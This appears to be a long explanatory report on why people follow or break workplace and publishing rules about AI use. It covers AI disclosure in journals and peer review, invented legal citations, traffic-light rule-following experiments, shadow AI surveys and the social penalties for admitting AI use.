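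Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of journals have one, but 76 disclosures are too few for a reliable test of whether policies affect disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) reported that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. However, He and Bu tested for a difference in the growth of AI use, not in disclosure.

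### A ban at the cancer research journals

The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose their use of AI and bans reviewers from using it. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran submissions to ten of the association's journals from 2021 to 2024 through an AI detector. For 2024, they found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments.

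Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the association required them to do so when they submitted a paper. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes this figure from a report in Nature. It appears to be a share of the authors whose text the detector flagged. If so, disclosure may have been several times more common than the one in 40 that He and Bu found. One possible explanation is that the association asked authors at submission, whereas many journals rely on authors to remember to add a sentence to the paper.

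The association banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. In the last quarter of that year, the number of reviewers' comments with AI-generated text fell from 46 to 34. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but their counts give 26%, so either the percentage or one of the counts must be wrong. If the counts are right, the drop is small enough to be chance. It also didn't last, as the detector flagged 348 comments in 2024, an average of 87 a quarter, almost twice the 46 before the ban.

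There was no comparison group of journals without a ban, so AI use might have risen even faster if these journals had not had one. The ban also may not explain why the rate was much lower among reviewers than among authors, who could use AI as long as they disclosed it. The kind of text someone is writing can evidently make a large difference by itself, since authors working under the same rule had more than twice as much AI in their abstracts as in their methods sections.

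Evanko and Di Natale's results also help in interpreting the ICML figures, because both studies used a detector made by Pangram Labs. In Evanko and Di Natale's study, the detector wrongly flagged only four of 12,908 reviewer comments from before ChatGPT's release. If it was as accurate at ICML, very few of the reviews it classed as AI-generated or mixed were written without AI, though some reviewers may have used only the grammar checkers that the ban exempted.

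### Lawyers and invented citations

AI models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations. Lawyers have had clear warning since 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two of them for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls fake citations the best-known AI mistake in legal work. A lawyer who files AI output without checking it has little excuse for not knowing why checking matters.

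Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a separate British count, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

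Neither number is a rate of rule-breaking, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI, or how many of those they checked. The 2,334 bad filings would be about 12% of 20,000 AI-assisted documents, but about 0.01% of 20 million. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Hicks reports that most of the people in these cases were representing themselves in court, so they were not lawyers working under an employer's AI policy.

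The database also doesn't capture all unchecked work. Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A lawyer who never checks anything won't appear in it if the AI tool gets the citations right or if nobody notices the errors.

This makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. If that is right, the decline may not mean that lawyers check more often, and they could even be checking less often because they trust the tools more.

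### A firm that had explained its rule

One case from 2026 shows in unusual detail what a firm had told its lawyers about using AI. On 9 April, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. Nine days later, senior partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge to apologise for false citations and other errors. AI had produced some of the errors, and others were ordinary human mistakes. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, including quotations that did not appear in the cases cited.

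The letter, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces, describes a thorough policy. The firm's manual requires lawyers to independently check every citation and answer from an AI program. Lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use any AI tool, and the firm tracks completion. The training warns repeatedly that AI invents cases and misquotes real ones, describes what happened to other lawyers who failed to check, and tells staff to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy, and the firm's separate review of citations also missed the errors.

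All of this is the firm's own account, and a firm apologising to a judge has an incentive to describe its policies as rigorous. But if the account is accurate, the firm gave its lawyers a reason for the rule and used training to make sure they saw it.

The letter does not explain why nobody checked. The motion was an emergency, so time may have been short. The lawyers may have expected the firm's citation review to catch any mistakes. Above the Law suggests that people gradually edit less carefully once AI has produced the draft. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) offers some support for this from outside the law. It describes a March 2026 study of service workers, in which the main reason for not checking AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

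A lawyer given a reason like the one in the firm's training learns that some citations will be false, but not which ones. The lawyer still has to look up every case, and most will be real. As the tools improve, each check becomes less likely to turn up a false citation, and a lawyer who fully accepts the reason may still decide that a given brief is probably fine.

People can also wrongly believe they have acted on the reason for a rule. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose AI tool put nonexistent cases into eight court filings. She said she believed the tool was connected to her firm's legal database and checked the citations itself. She needed to know what the tool could do, and a better explanation of why citations need checking would not have helped, because she thought the tool had already checked them.

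The Sullivan & Cromwell case shows only that giving a reason for a rule, even repeating it in compulsory training, does not guarantee that people follow the rule. The errors got past the lawyers who prepared the motion and the firm's own review, and the firm learned of them from another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner. The reasons may still have had an effect. The training may have led hundreds of the firm's lawyers to check their citations, and no court would have had occasion to write about them.

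## Why would anyone follow a rule that comes without a reason?

Most of the ICML reviewers who kept to the ban on AI gave the policy itself as their reason, and far fewer mentioned anything it might protect. Behavioural economists have tested whether people will follow a rule just because it is a rule, even when it serves no purpose. Their experiments don't involve AI tools, but they measure how much people still obey without the boss, the penalty and the possible victim that usually come with a workplace rule.

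### A red light that protects nobody

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them Americans who do small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the main experiment, each participant starts with 20 money units, worth $1, and loses one unit every second. A click sends a circle across the screen to a red traffic light, where it stops. A second click sends it on to the finish line, and the participant keeps the money left. The light turns green after 12 seconds, but the second click also works while it is red.

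In an experiment from *Why people follow rules*, participants read that they would earn the most by finishing as fast as possible and that they could click whenever they liked. They also read a rule, with no reason given: "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." They worked alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed no one. According to the paper's supplement, people who waited typically earned a bonus of $0.35, compared with $0.85 for those who didn't, so obeying cost about 50 cents, or more than half of the possible bonus.

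Even so, 70% of participants waited for the green light. The figure was 58% among participants who first had to answer two questions about what each choice would earn them. The questions may have corrected misunderstandings, but they also drew attention to the money. Gächter and colleagues suggest that many people follow a rule by default and reconsider once they notice what it costs.

Stopping at a red light is also a habit, so the researchers built an abstract version in which participants had to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared. About 60% obeyed, and so did 60% of students given the traffic light task in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham.

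In one run in 2021, only 25% of participants obeyed, far fewer than in the other runs. Gächter and colleagues set it aside because 60% of participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before, which are good reasons to doubt the data. However, people who had done the task before obeyed less (15%) than people who were new to it (32%), which would matter for workplaces if familiarity was part of the cause. Only 40 people in the traffic light task had neither problem, too few to tell whether it was.

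### Four motives for obeying

Gächter and colleagues explain their results with a framework called CRISP, in which rule conformity (C) depends on respect for rules (R), extrinsic incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), meaning concern for others. An employee might keep client data out of a chatbot simply because the rule says to (R), because a breach could lead to a warning (I), because colleagues obey the rule or would disapprove of a breach (S), or because a breach could harm the client (P).

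Giving a reason could strengthen some of the four motives, most naturally concern for others, by telling employees whom a breach could hurt. A warning about penalties works through incentives. A rule with neither a reason nor a warning has to rely on respect for rules, social expectations, and whatever employees already know about the penalties and the harm.

In the basic traffic light task, obeying costs money and affects nobody else, so the only remaining reasons to obey are social expectations and respect for rules. Social expectations were strong even though the rule had no justification. The researchers asked people who had only read the instructions how most others would judge each choice. Nearly 80% said that others would find waiting very appropriate, and 90% said that others would find breaking the rule inappropriate.

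To separate the two motives, the researchers asked new participants whether they would obey in each of five scenarios, ranging from one where hardly anyone else obeyed to one where almost everyone did. In this group, 20% would obey in every scenario, 34% in none, and 31% only once enough others did. The remaining 15% showed no consistent pattern. For another group, the scenarios varied by how many people would disapprove of a breach, and 19% would obey in all of them. Including a later replication raises the shares who would always obey to 23% in the first group and 22% in the second.

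About a fifth to a quarter of people seem willing to follow a pointless rule whatever others do, and a similar share whatever others think. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so we can't tell how many would follow the rule regardless of both. That share could be smaller, since someone who would obey when nobody else does might still stop if nobody minded.

### How rule-breaking spreads

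A colleague's example should influence the people who obey only when enough others do. Gächter and colleagues tested this by having participants repeat the task while other circles on the screen replayed the moves of up to six earlier participants. In this second round, 77% obeyed with no peers on the screen, compared with 55% when six peers all ran the red light. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered obedience by about eight percentage points. When every peer waited, obedience rose only slightly, and that increase could be due to chance.

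Seeing others break the rule still affected participants when they did the task a third time, alone again. Those who had seen more rule-breaking were more likely to break the rule themselves.

An impressive 55% of participants obeyed after watching six people ignore the rule. But obedience fell by 22 points after they had watched strangers for less than half a minute, and colleagues can watch one another for years. A reviewer in the published peer reviews of *Why people follow rules* warned that peer influence could be "much, much stronger" over repeated rounds.

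Other experiments mostly support the finding that rule-breaking spreads. *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 7,033 people who had to take one of two paths through a maze. It made no difference whether the rule-breaker belonged to the participant's own group. In *People are conditional rule followers* (Desmet and Engel, 2021), participants obeyed more when others did, but learning that few others obeyed did not make them obey less. It isn't clear why the results differ.

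The best workplace evidence on whether rule-breaking spreads concerns theft. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, hired people to catalogue books for a university library. Some first had to read newspaper articles about celebrities who had evaded tax and record the amounts. They worked just as hard as the others but were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to steal pens from their desks. In the researchers' laboratory experiments, seeing one person cheat in a dice game raised rule-breaking by about 20 points in the same game and in a similar one, but by only 6 points in a traffic light task, which could be chance. Goerg and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking spreads most easily between situations people see as similar. If so, an employee who sees a colleague paste client data into a chatbot may become more careless with other data rules,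 but not necessarily with rules about expenses.

These results give employers a reason to be careful when citing statistics about shadow AI. A security briefing that cites 45% of employees using banned AI tools may alarm managers, but staff also learn from it that breaking the rule is common. Most employees in the Melbourne study already knew of colleagues who had used AI inappropriately. Managers who tolerate breaches could set an even worse example.

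### What harm and punishment add

In their last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added two motives that the basic task leaves out, concern for others and fear of punishment. In the harm condition, they set aside $1 for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule. Two other conditions kept the donation and added a 10% or 90% chance that the computer would inspect the participant's decision and take the whole bonus if it broke the rule. About 500 people took part in each condition, and all answered the questions about earnings first. Someone who obeyed earned about $0.35 in every condition.

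| Condition | Average bonus for breaking the rule | Share who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | $0.85 | 55% |
| Breach cancels a $1 donation | $0.85 | 61% |
| Same, with a 10% chance of punishment | about $0.77 | 62% |
| Same, with a 90% chance of punishment | about $0.09 | 78% |

The donation raised obedience by about 7 points, although with groups of this size the true effect could be from about 1 to 13 points. The 10% chance of punishment added almost nothing, but raising it to 90% added another 16 points.

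Despite the 10% result, a small risk of punishment may still work if the penalty is large enough. Losing an 85-cent bonus one time in ten leaves a rule-breaker much better off than someone who obeys, and breaking the rule stops paying only when the chance of inspection reaches about 59%. At work, a single breach can get someone fired, so even a small risk could outweigh the time saved. More surprisingly, 22% broke the rule when punishment was almost certain and obeying paid about four times as much. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some were gambling, some did what they expected others to do, and a few may have been defiant.

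The 7 points can't be attributed to the stated reason alone, because the harm condition changed the facts as well as the explanation. The rule protected nothing in the basic task, but in the harm condition a charity lost money when someone broke it. To test the effect of a stated reason by itself, researchers would have to put the donation at risk for everyone and tell only half of the participants about it.

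The difference matters because most rules on AI use already protect something. Pasting a client's accounts into a public chatbot is risky whether or not the employer says so. Employees who have guessed a rule's purpose would learn little from an explanation, so its effect could be smaller than 7 points. It could also be larger, since exposing a client's finances is much worse than costing a charity a dollar.

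People also depended less on others in the harm condition. The share who said they would obey in every scenario rose from about 27% in the basic task to 39% when a donation was at stake. If a stated reason works in a similar way, it might do more to keep people following a rule when colleagues break it than to raise obedience at the start. This is speculative, because nobody in these experiments both knew of a harm and watched peers break the rule.

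### Does it matter who sets the rule?

AI systems increasingly give people instructions as well as take them. For example, a company could have an AI agent assign work to staff and tell them which checks to complete. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people are less likely to obey a rule given without a reason when it comes from an AI rather than a human.

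In a December 2025 experiment, 977 Americans each saw a screen with 20 coins worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus before pressing the button. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20. Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another user of the same research website had chosen it.

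Participants obeyed the rule at almost the same rate whether it came from ChatGPT (64.3%) or a person (63.9%). The researchers ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 points in either direction, their threshold for one that would matter. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to the person, but closeness didn't significantly affect whether they obeyed in the task. In the scenario questions, however, people who felt closer to whoever had set the rule, human or AI, were more willing to obey.

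This suggests that people will follow an unexplained rule even when its author has no special standing. Alternatively, participants may have ignored the stated author and responded to the researchers, who had put the rule on the screen and were paying them. The result doesn't show that employees would obey an AI as readily as their manager, because the person in the comparison was a stranger with no authority over anyone.

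### Legitimacy in companies

An employer, unlike a stranger on a research website, has a continuing relationship with its employees. The psychologist Tom Tyler and the management researcher Steven Blader studied how this relationship affects obedience. Their central idea is legitimacy, which Tyler (2005) describes in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* as employees' belief that their organisation is entitled to their obedience. An employee who believes this might follow a rule against putting client data into a chatbot without knowing the reason for it. Tyler and Blader also looked at whether employees thought the company's values matched their own.

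The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence* describes 2005 research based on two surveys, one of 540 employees of a multinational bank and one of 4,430 employees across the United States. In the second survey, 831 supervisors also rated their employees' behaviour. Both surveys asked how often people followed policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they ignored rules. They also asked how closely supervisors watched for breaches and how much getting caught would hurt.

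In an article for New York University's Stern School of Business, Blader and Tyler conclude that legitimacy and shared values generally matter more than monitoring and punishment. The bank survey supported this for ordinary compliance, obeying rules when unobserved, and rule-breaking. The national survey supported it for the last two, but there monitoring and punishment had more influence on ordinary compliance. Employees who expected their supervisors to notice what they did also reported more compliance of both kinds and less rule-breaking.

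Obeying a rule when nobody is watching is the most relevant of the three for AI rules, because an employer can't see what staff type into a chatbot on their own phones. It is also the hardest to measure, because the surveys had to rely on what employees said they did, and supervisors could hardly correct accounts of behavior they hadn't seen.

The questions on legitimacy and on following rules also overlap. One item on legitimacy was the statement "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". People who agree with this will probably also say that they follow their supervisor's policies, whatever they actually do. Because both surveys only compared employees with one another, they can't show that legitimacy causes obedience. Employees who like their company may give favourable answers to every question, and people who already follow the rules may come to see them as legitimate.

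Tyler argues that legitimacy comes mainly from fair procedures, so an employer that treats staff fairly should need to give fewer reasons for each rule. But Tyler also warns that obedience is harder to secure when people don't see the forbidden behaviour as immoral, citing illegal software copying as an example. Many employees probably see using a chatbot to finish a report the same way. They may accept that the company has the right to ban it and still feel they are doing nothing wrong.

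The Institute for Public Relations draws the stronger conclusion that companies can't combine the two approaches, because monitoring may undermine employees' own motivation. It advises managers to reduce or even eliminate monitoring. The evidence here doesn't justify that advice for AI rules. In the national survey, employees who expected supervisors to notice their behaviour reported following rules more. In the traffic light task, 57% said they would obey in every scenario when punishment was likely, compared with 41% when it was unlikely. Monitoring could still damage trust over several years, which a task lasting a few minutes would not reveal.

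### From the laboratory to the office

An employer who reads that 55 to 70% of people obey a pointless rule has some grounds to expect more people to obey a sensible one. Gross and De Dreu (2020), in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, found that people who follow arbitrary, costly rules also behave more honestly, so these tasks seem to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Gächter and colleagues expect respect for rules to matter more in real life, where rules have meaning and people connect them with their values. Employees also have jobs and reputations to protect.

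But the traffic light task makes obedience easy in ways that an office doesn't. It takes five to seven minutes, participants have only just read the rule, and the red light is in front of them when they decide. An employee may have last read the AI policy when they joined the company. The rule in the experiment is also clear, unlike a policy that allows "minor" AI use.

The temptation is also much smaller in the traffic light task than at work, because breaking the rule earns only about 50 cents, once. An employee who could save half an hour a day with a forbidden chatbot would save about 110 hours over a year of 220 working days. The employer may also be demanding faster work while prohibiting the tool that would make it possible, whereas participants in the task had no deadline and no manager waiting for the result.

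Obedience doesn't necessarily wear off with repetition. Participants who did the traffic light task three times without seeing any peers obeyed more in the second and third rounds than in the first. In a similar task that Gächter and colleagues cite, about 61% of people obeyed, and about 62% of the same people obeyed a month later. However, neither task tested people nearly as many times as an employee has to resist using a chatbot. Someone who is tempted once each workday and obeys 99% of the time still has almost a 90% chance of breaking the rule at least once in a year. A survey that asked such employees whether they had ever broken the rule would therefore make them look much less obedient than observing them on a single day would.

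Participants may also have obeyed because they were taking part in research. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk need good ratings to get more jobs, and one of the paper's reviewers asked whether some had feared a bad rating for breaking the rule. The Nottingham students had no such ratings and obeyed at about the same rate, but they were less anonymous. Gächter and colleagues answer the broader objection by saying that obedience to the experimenter is what they set out to study, since every rule is a demand from someone. This is reasonable, but people may be more willing to obey a researcher for 12 seconds than an employer for a whole career.

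The ICML trial suggests that the gap between the laboratory and real work could be large. In the traffic light task, almost everyone had a financial reason to move early, so the rule probably changed the behaviour of most people who waited. At ICML, the ban reduced detectable AI use by only about a fifth. More than a third of reviews showed no sign of AI even under the permissive policy, so many reviewers who appeared to obey the ban might have written without AI anyway.

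## Why do employees break AI rules they know about?

Employees who knowingly break an AI rule usually gain something by it, such as finishing a report on time. Giving a reason can help if they didn't know what the rule protects, but it helps much less if they have no decent approved tool, their manager ignores the rule, or they would lose pay or credit by obeying it.

### They don't see the harm

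A stated reason should work best on employees who know a rule but see no point in it, and there are many of them. In Microsoft's UK survey, only 32% of respondents were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data entered into consumer AI tools. In a May 2025 survey for the software company ManageEngine, reported by the trade site APMdigest, 60% of employees recommended better education about the risks.

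Many people who use unapproved AI tools already know that AI is risky. Nanji's *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees* reports on a survey of 1,003 employed Americans that the news site Cybernews ran in August 2025. In the survey, 59% of respondents said they used AI tools their employer had not approved, and 89% of all respondents said they were aware of the risks. Even if the other 11% all used unapproved tools, at least four-fifths of the people using such tools knew there were risks. Three-quarters of the people using unapproved tools said they had shared possibly sensitive information.

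Employees can know that AI is risky in general without knowing the reason for a particular rule. An employee might worry about a chatbot inventing facts without realising that the company behind it may keep a client's accounts. A specific explanation could still help that employee. However, only 57% of respondents in the same survey said they would stop using unapproved tools after a data breach, according to Techstrong.ai's *Shadow AI Is the Silent Data Risk Taking Over Workplaces*. Even a breach, which would show the harm more vividly than a written policy, might not be enough to stop many of them.

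Most of the 59% who used unapproved tools were probably not defying a ban. Only 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, so a strict ban applied to at most about one in six of those users. Others may have broken a narrower rule, but 39% of all employees said their company had no policy on shadow AI or that they didn't know of one.

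### The approved tool isn't good enough

In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools. Pressat's *The AI approval paradox* (2025), the survey's press release, reports that 33% of employees who use approved tools found them fully adequate. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread as a share of all employees, but at most 17% of all employees have an approved tool that fully meets their needs.

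The press release also promotes nexos.ai, which sells companies a platform for approved AI tools and would benefit if employers decided their current tools were inadequate. "Fully" is also a strict standard, since an employee could be missing only one minor feature. The published figures don't compare people who have good tools with people who have bad ones, so they can't show that bad tools cause shadow AI. Netskope's network records are more persuasive, because the share of AI users on personal accounts fell as company-managed accounts spread.

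The clearest examples come from *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, the interview study of 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight of them worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of the eight admitted to using it secretly. Three participants used a personal laptop to keep the AI off company devices.

These participants had more to lose from a ban than their sighted colleagues. One described using a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, to search for an error in 1,000 lines of code. Checking the code character by character could take a whole day, but ChatGPT pointed to missing parentheses on line 998. An approved tool doesn't always solve the problem. One participant's employer had built its own version of ChatGPT, but the participant couldn't use it because it didn't work with assistive technology.

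The figure of five out of eight comes from far too small a sample to estimate how common secret use is, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. But the interviews show why explaining a rule might not get people to follow it. One participant described the choice as using AI behind the scenes or risking "lower productivity and being slower". Even if that person fully accepted that the company's code might leak, they would still face the same choice. Knowing the reason might at least affect how they break the rule, for example by leading them to keep client data out of the chatbot.

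Employees also break AI rules for convenience. In Microsoft's survey, 41% of respondents said they chose unapproved tools because they were used to them in their personal lives. Some of these people may already have an adequate approved tool, and a good explanation could persuade them to switch because switching would take little effort.

### Their manager allows it

In the Cybernews survey, 57% of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it, and another 16% said their manager didn't care. The 57% amounts to about a third of all employees surveyed. The figure relies on employees' accounts of their managers, and people who use unapproved tools have a motive to believe that their boss approves.

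If the manager really approves, it isn't clear that the employee is breaking a rule. The written policy prohibits the tool, but the person who assigns the work and decides on promotions is happy with it. Many employees would reasonably conclude that the policy is out of date or that nobody takes it seriously. They would weigh any reason printed in the policy against that impression and against the example of their colleagues. Other people's example lowered obedience in the traffic light experiments.

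The explanation may therefore need to reach managers first. A manager who knows why client data must stay out of public chatbots can stop that use and allow harmless ones. But managers face the same temptation as their staff. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved AI tools. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* reports a survey of 2,000 employees at large UK and US companies in which 69% of top executives put speed ahead of security.

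In the study of blind and low-vision professionals, one interviewee who sometimes supervised others had "turned a blind eye" to AI use several times. The interviewee was comfortable doing so as long as people used AI responsibly and their work seemed to improve. This may be sensible management, but it leaves staff to work out which company rules they have to follow.

### Following the rule takes too much effort

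Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They found that employees weigh the benefits of complying against the drawbacks, including the burden on themselves. They proposed that each employee has a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they will put into security for the company's sake, and complies less once it is used up.

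Suppose an employee will tolerate 30 minutes of security work a week, and the company's rules on passwords, encryption and suspicious emails already take 23. That leaves seven minutes for a rule on AI. The employee works on five client documents a week and would save half an hour a day by using a chatbot.

| AI use rule | Cost of obeying | Minutes a week | Total with existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
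| Remove client details before using a chatbot | 4 minutes for each document | 20 | 43 |
| Use an approved tool that may receive client data | 1 extra minute for each document | 5 | 28 |
| Do not use any chatbot | 30 minutes a day of lost time savings | 150 | 173 |

Only the approved tool fits into the time the employee has. Under the first rule, they can clean one document properly and part of a second. They might then stop cleaning documents, or keep going and neglect something else, such as encrypting files.

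Beautement and colleagues argue that organisations can change the budget of effort employees are willing to put into following rules, and giving a reason is one plausible way. If a good explanation raised the budget to 35 minutes, the employee could clean three documents instead of one. Scrapping an old rule that takes ten minutes a week would free up enough time for four. But cleaning all five would take 43 minutes, and following the total ban would take 173. An explanation is unlikely to persuade anyone to give up that much time.

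The minutes are invented, and interviews with 17 people can't show that employees keep such a running total. Later research supports the broader point that rules fail when they get in the way of work. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they did not comply with security policies, and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. AI rules probably make this conflict worse, because ignoring a ban on chatbots gets someone help with the work itself, while ignoring a rule on encrypting files saves only the effort of encrypting them.

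### They have an excuse

People can accept a rule in general and still find an excuse for breaking it in a particular case. Criminologists call this neutralisation, because the excuse neutralises the guilt that would otherwise stop them. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, applied the idea to company security policies. They gave employees scenarios in which someone broke a policy, asked how likely they would be to do the same, and measured how much they agreed with various excuses, such as that it is OK to violate the policy "if no harm is done".

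Employees who agreed more with excuses for breaking a policy were more likely to say they would break it, and agreement with the excuses predicted this better than fear of sanctions did. Several of these excuses apply easily to AI rules, but explaining the reason for a rule would counter only some of them.

| Excuse | What an employee might think | What a stated reason could do |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of injury | "Pasting this in won't hurt anyone." | Answer it directly, by describing the harm |
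| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody explained the policy to me." | Answer it in part, if the employee reads the reason |
| Defence of necessity | "I had no other way to meet the deadline." | Very little, because the deadline is still there |
| Metaphor of the ledger | "I do a lot for this company, so I can break one rule." | Very little, because the employee already admits it is wrong |

Necessity may be the most common of these excuses for breaking AI rules. In the survey that TechIntelPro reported, 63% of employees thought it was acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company had no approved option.

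Knowing the reason for a rule can also give employees an excuse to break it. An employee who learns that a rule exists to protect clients' identities may delete the client's name from a set of accounts and paste the rest into an AI tool, although the accounts can still identify the company.

Like Tyler and Blader's surveys, the study relied on what people said and asked overlapping questions, so it can't show that excuses cause violations. People may decide to use the chatbot first and think of the excuse afterwards. If so, answering the excuse would change little.

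### Obeying a disclosure rule can cost them credit

Employees who admit to using AI may lose credit for the work, which gives them an additional reason to break disclosure rules. Keeping client data out of a chatbot only loses them some time. The risk of losing credit could help explain why so few journal authors disclose their AI use.

*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with managers at a major consulting firm. The researchers hired two master's students as junior analysts to write four research briefs, short documents that pitch a project to a potential client. The analysts wrote each brief without AI, then revised it with ChatGPT. For at least one brief each, 92 managers rated the quality of both versions on a seven-point scale and estimated how many hours each version had taken. The managers were randomly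 assigned to two groups, so that 43 knew which version involved ChatGPT and 49 did not.

| How managers judged the ChatGPT version, compared with the original | Managers who did not know | Managers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.39 points higher | 0.17 points higher, which could be chance |
| Estimated hours of work | About 8% more, which could be chance | About 27% fewer |

Using ChatGPT improved an analyst's rating for the brief if the analyst kept quiet about it, but when the analyst disclosed it, the rating did not clearly improve and the analyst got less credit for effort. The ChatGPT versions had taken more time in total, because the analysts had built them from the finished originals. In ordinary work, though, managers would often be right to assume that AI had saved time.

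The result for effort is stronger than the one for quality. The drop from 0.39 to 0.17 could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosure makes managers rate the work lower. The students also used an old version of ChatGPT, and managers may have become more comfortable with AI since.

Managers who didn't know which version was which could not tell them apart. About 78% thought the analysts had used ChatGPT for the revised version, and 73% thought so for the original. An analyst could therefore hide AI use with little risk of detection, but would still be suspected of it. Of the managers who had been told that a brief involved no AI, 44% still believed that it did.

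### Workers expect the penalty

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested how workers behave when someone who can affect their future work sees how much they rely on AI. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories. After each choice, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. The AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any worker was alone. An HR specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of being invited back at double the pay.

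The HR specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. To look less dependent on AI, those workers switched less often than the others (26.2% of the time versus 30.5%), and they were less accurate as a result (76.4% versus 79.1%).

Workers cut back on AI when their use was visible, even though Almog had told all of them that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI help. Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they cut back just as much. If employees distrust such assurances, they may not believe an employer that explains why it collects disclosures and promises not to hold them against anyone.

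The workers had some reason to be suspicious. When Almog invited some of them back and asked them to score one another, they marked people down for using AI, even though they earned more by picking accurate partners. Each percentage point of accuracy added about one point to a worker's score, and each percentage point of AI use subtracted 0.36. By this measure, the workers had overreacted, because cutting their AI use by 4.3 percentage points would have raised their scores by about 1.5 points, while the accuracy they lost would have lowered them by 2.7.

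Almog's workers couldn't hide their AI use, so they used it less. Most employees under a disclosure rule can instead use AI as much as they like and not mention it. Under the same scoring, someone who switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time and was taken for a non-user would avoid a penalty of about 11 points without losing any accuracy.

### Lower pay and distrust

The penalty for using AI can extend to pay. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid workers less when the workers had used AI. This held for different kinds of work, for both hypothetical pay and real payments to gig workers, and regardless of how participants rated the quality of the output. Participants paid less partly because they thought the worker had put in less effort, and partly because they gave the worker less credit for the main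 ideas.

Other experiments have found similar attitudes. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes four experiments that Jessica Reif, a researcher at Duke University, and colleagues ran with more than 4,400 people. Reif became interested in the subject after employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI because of how others might react. In a poster on the research, Reif (2024) reports that people see AI users as less competent and less motivated, and suggests this may discourage employees from disclosing their use.

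Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had people earn a £1 bonus by counting pictures in a grid, with or without AI help. The researchers then gave 491 other people 40p each, which these participants could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses, at 1p for every 5p destroyed. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used AI for every task, although they gained nothing from doing so.

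Participants also distrusted people who said they had not used AI. They destroyed more of the bonus when someone reported no AI use than when they could see that the person had used none. But they punished heavy users less when those users reported their own use than when participants could see it. This may give heavy users who expect to get caught a modest reason to be honest, but those who can hide their use have less reason to admit it.

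Counting pictures for a bonus isn't much like office work. People may resent someone who skips a tedious test of effort more than a colleague who uses AI to write a better report. But workers report similar problems in real jobs. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker whose managers came to assume that AI had done all of his good work. He thinks this stalled a promotion.
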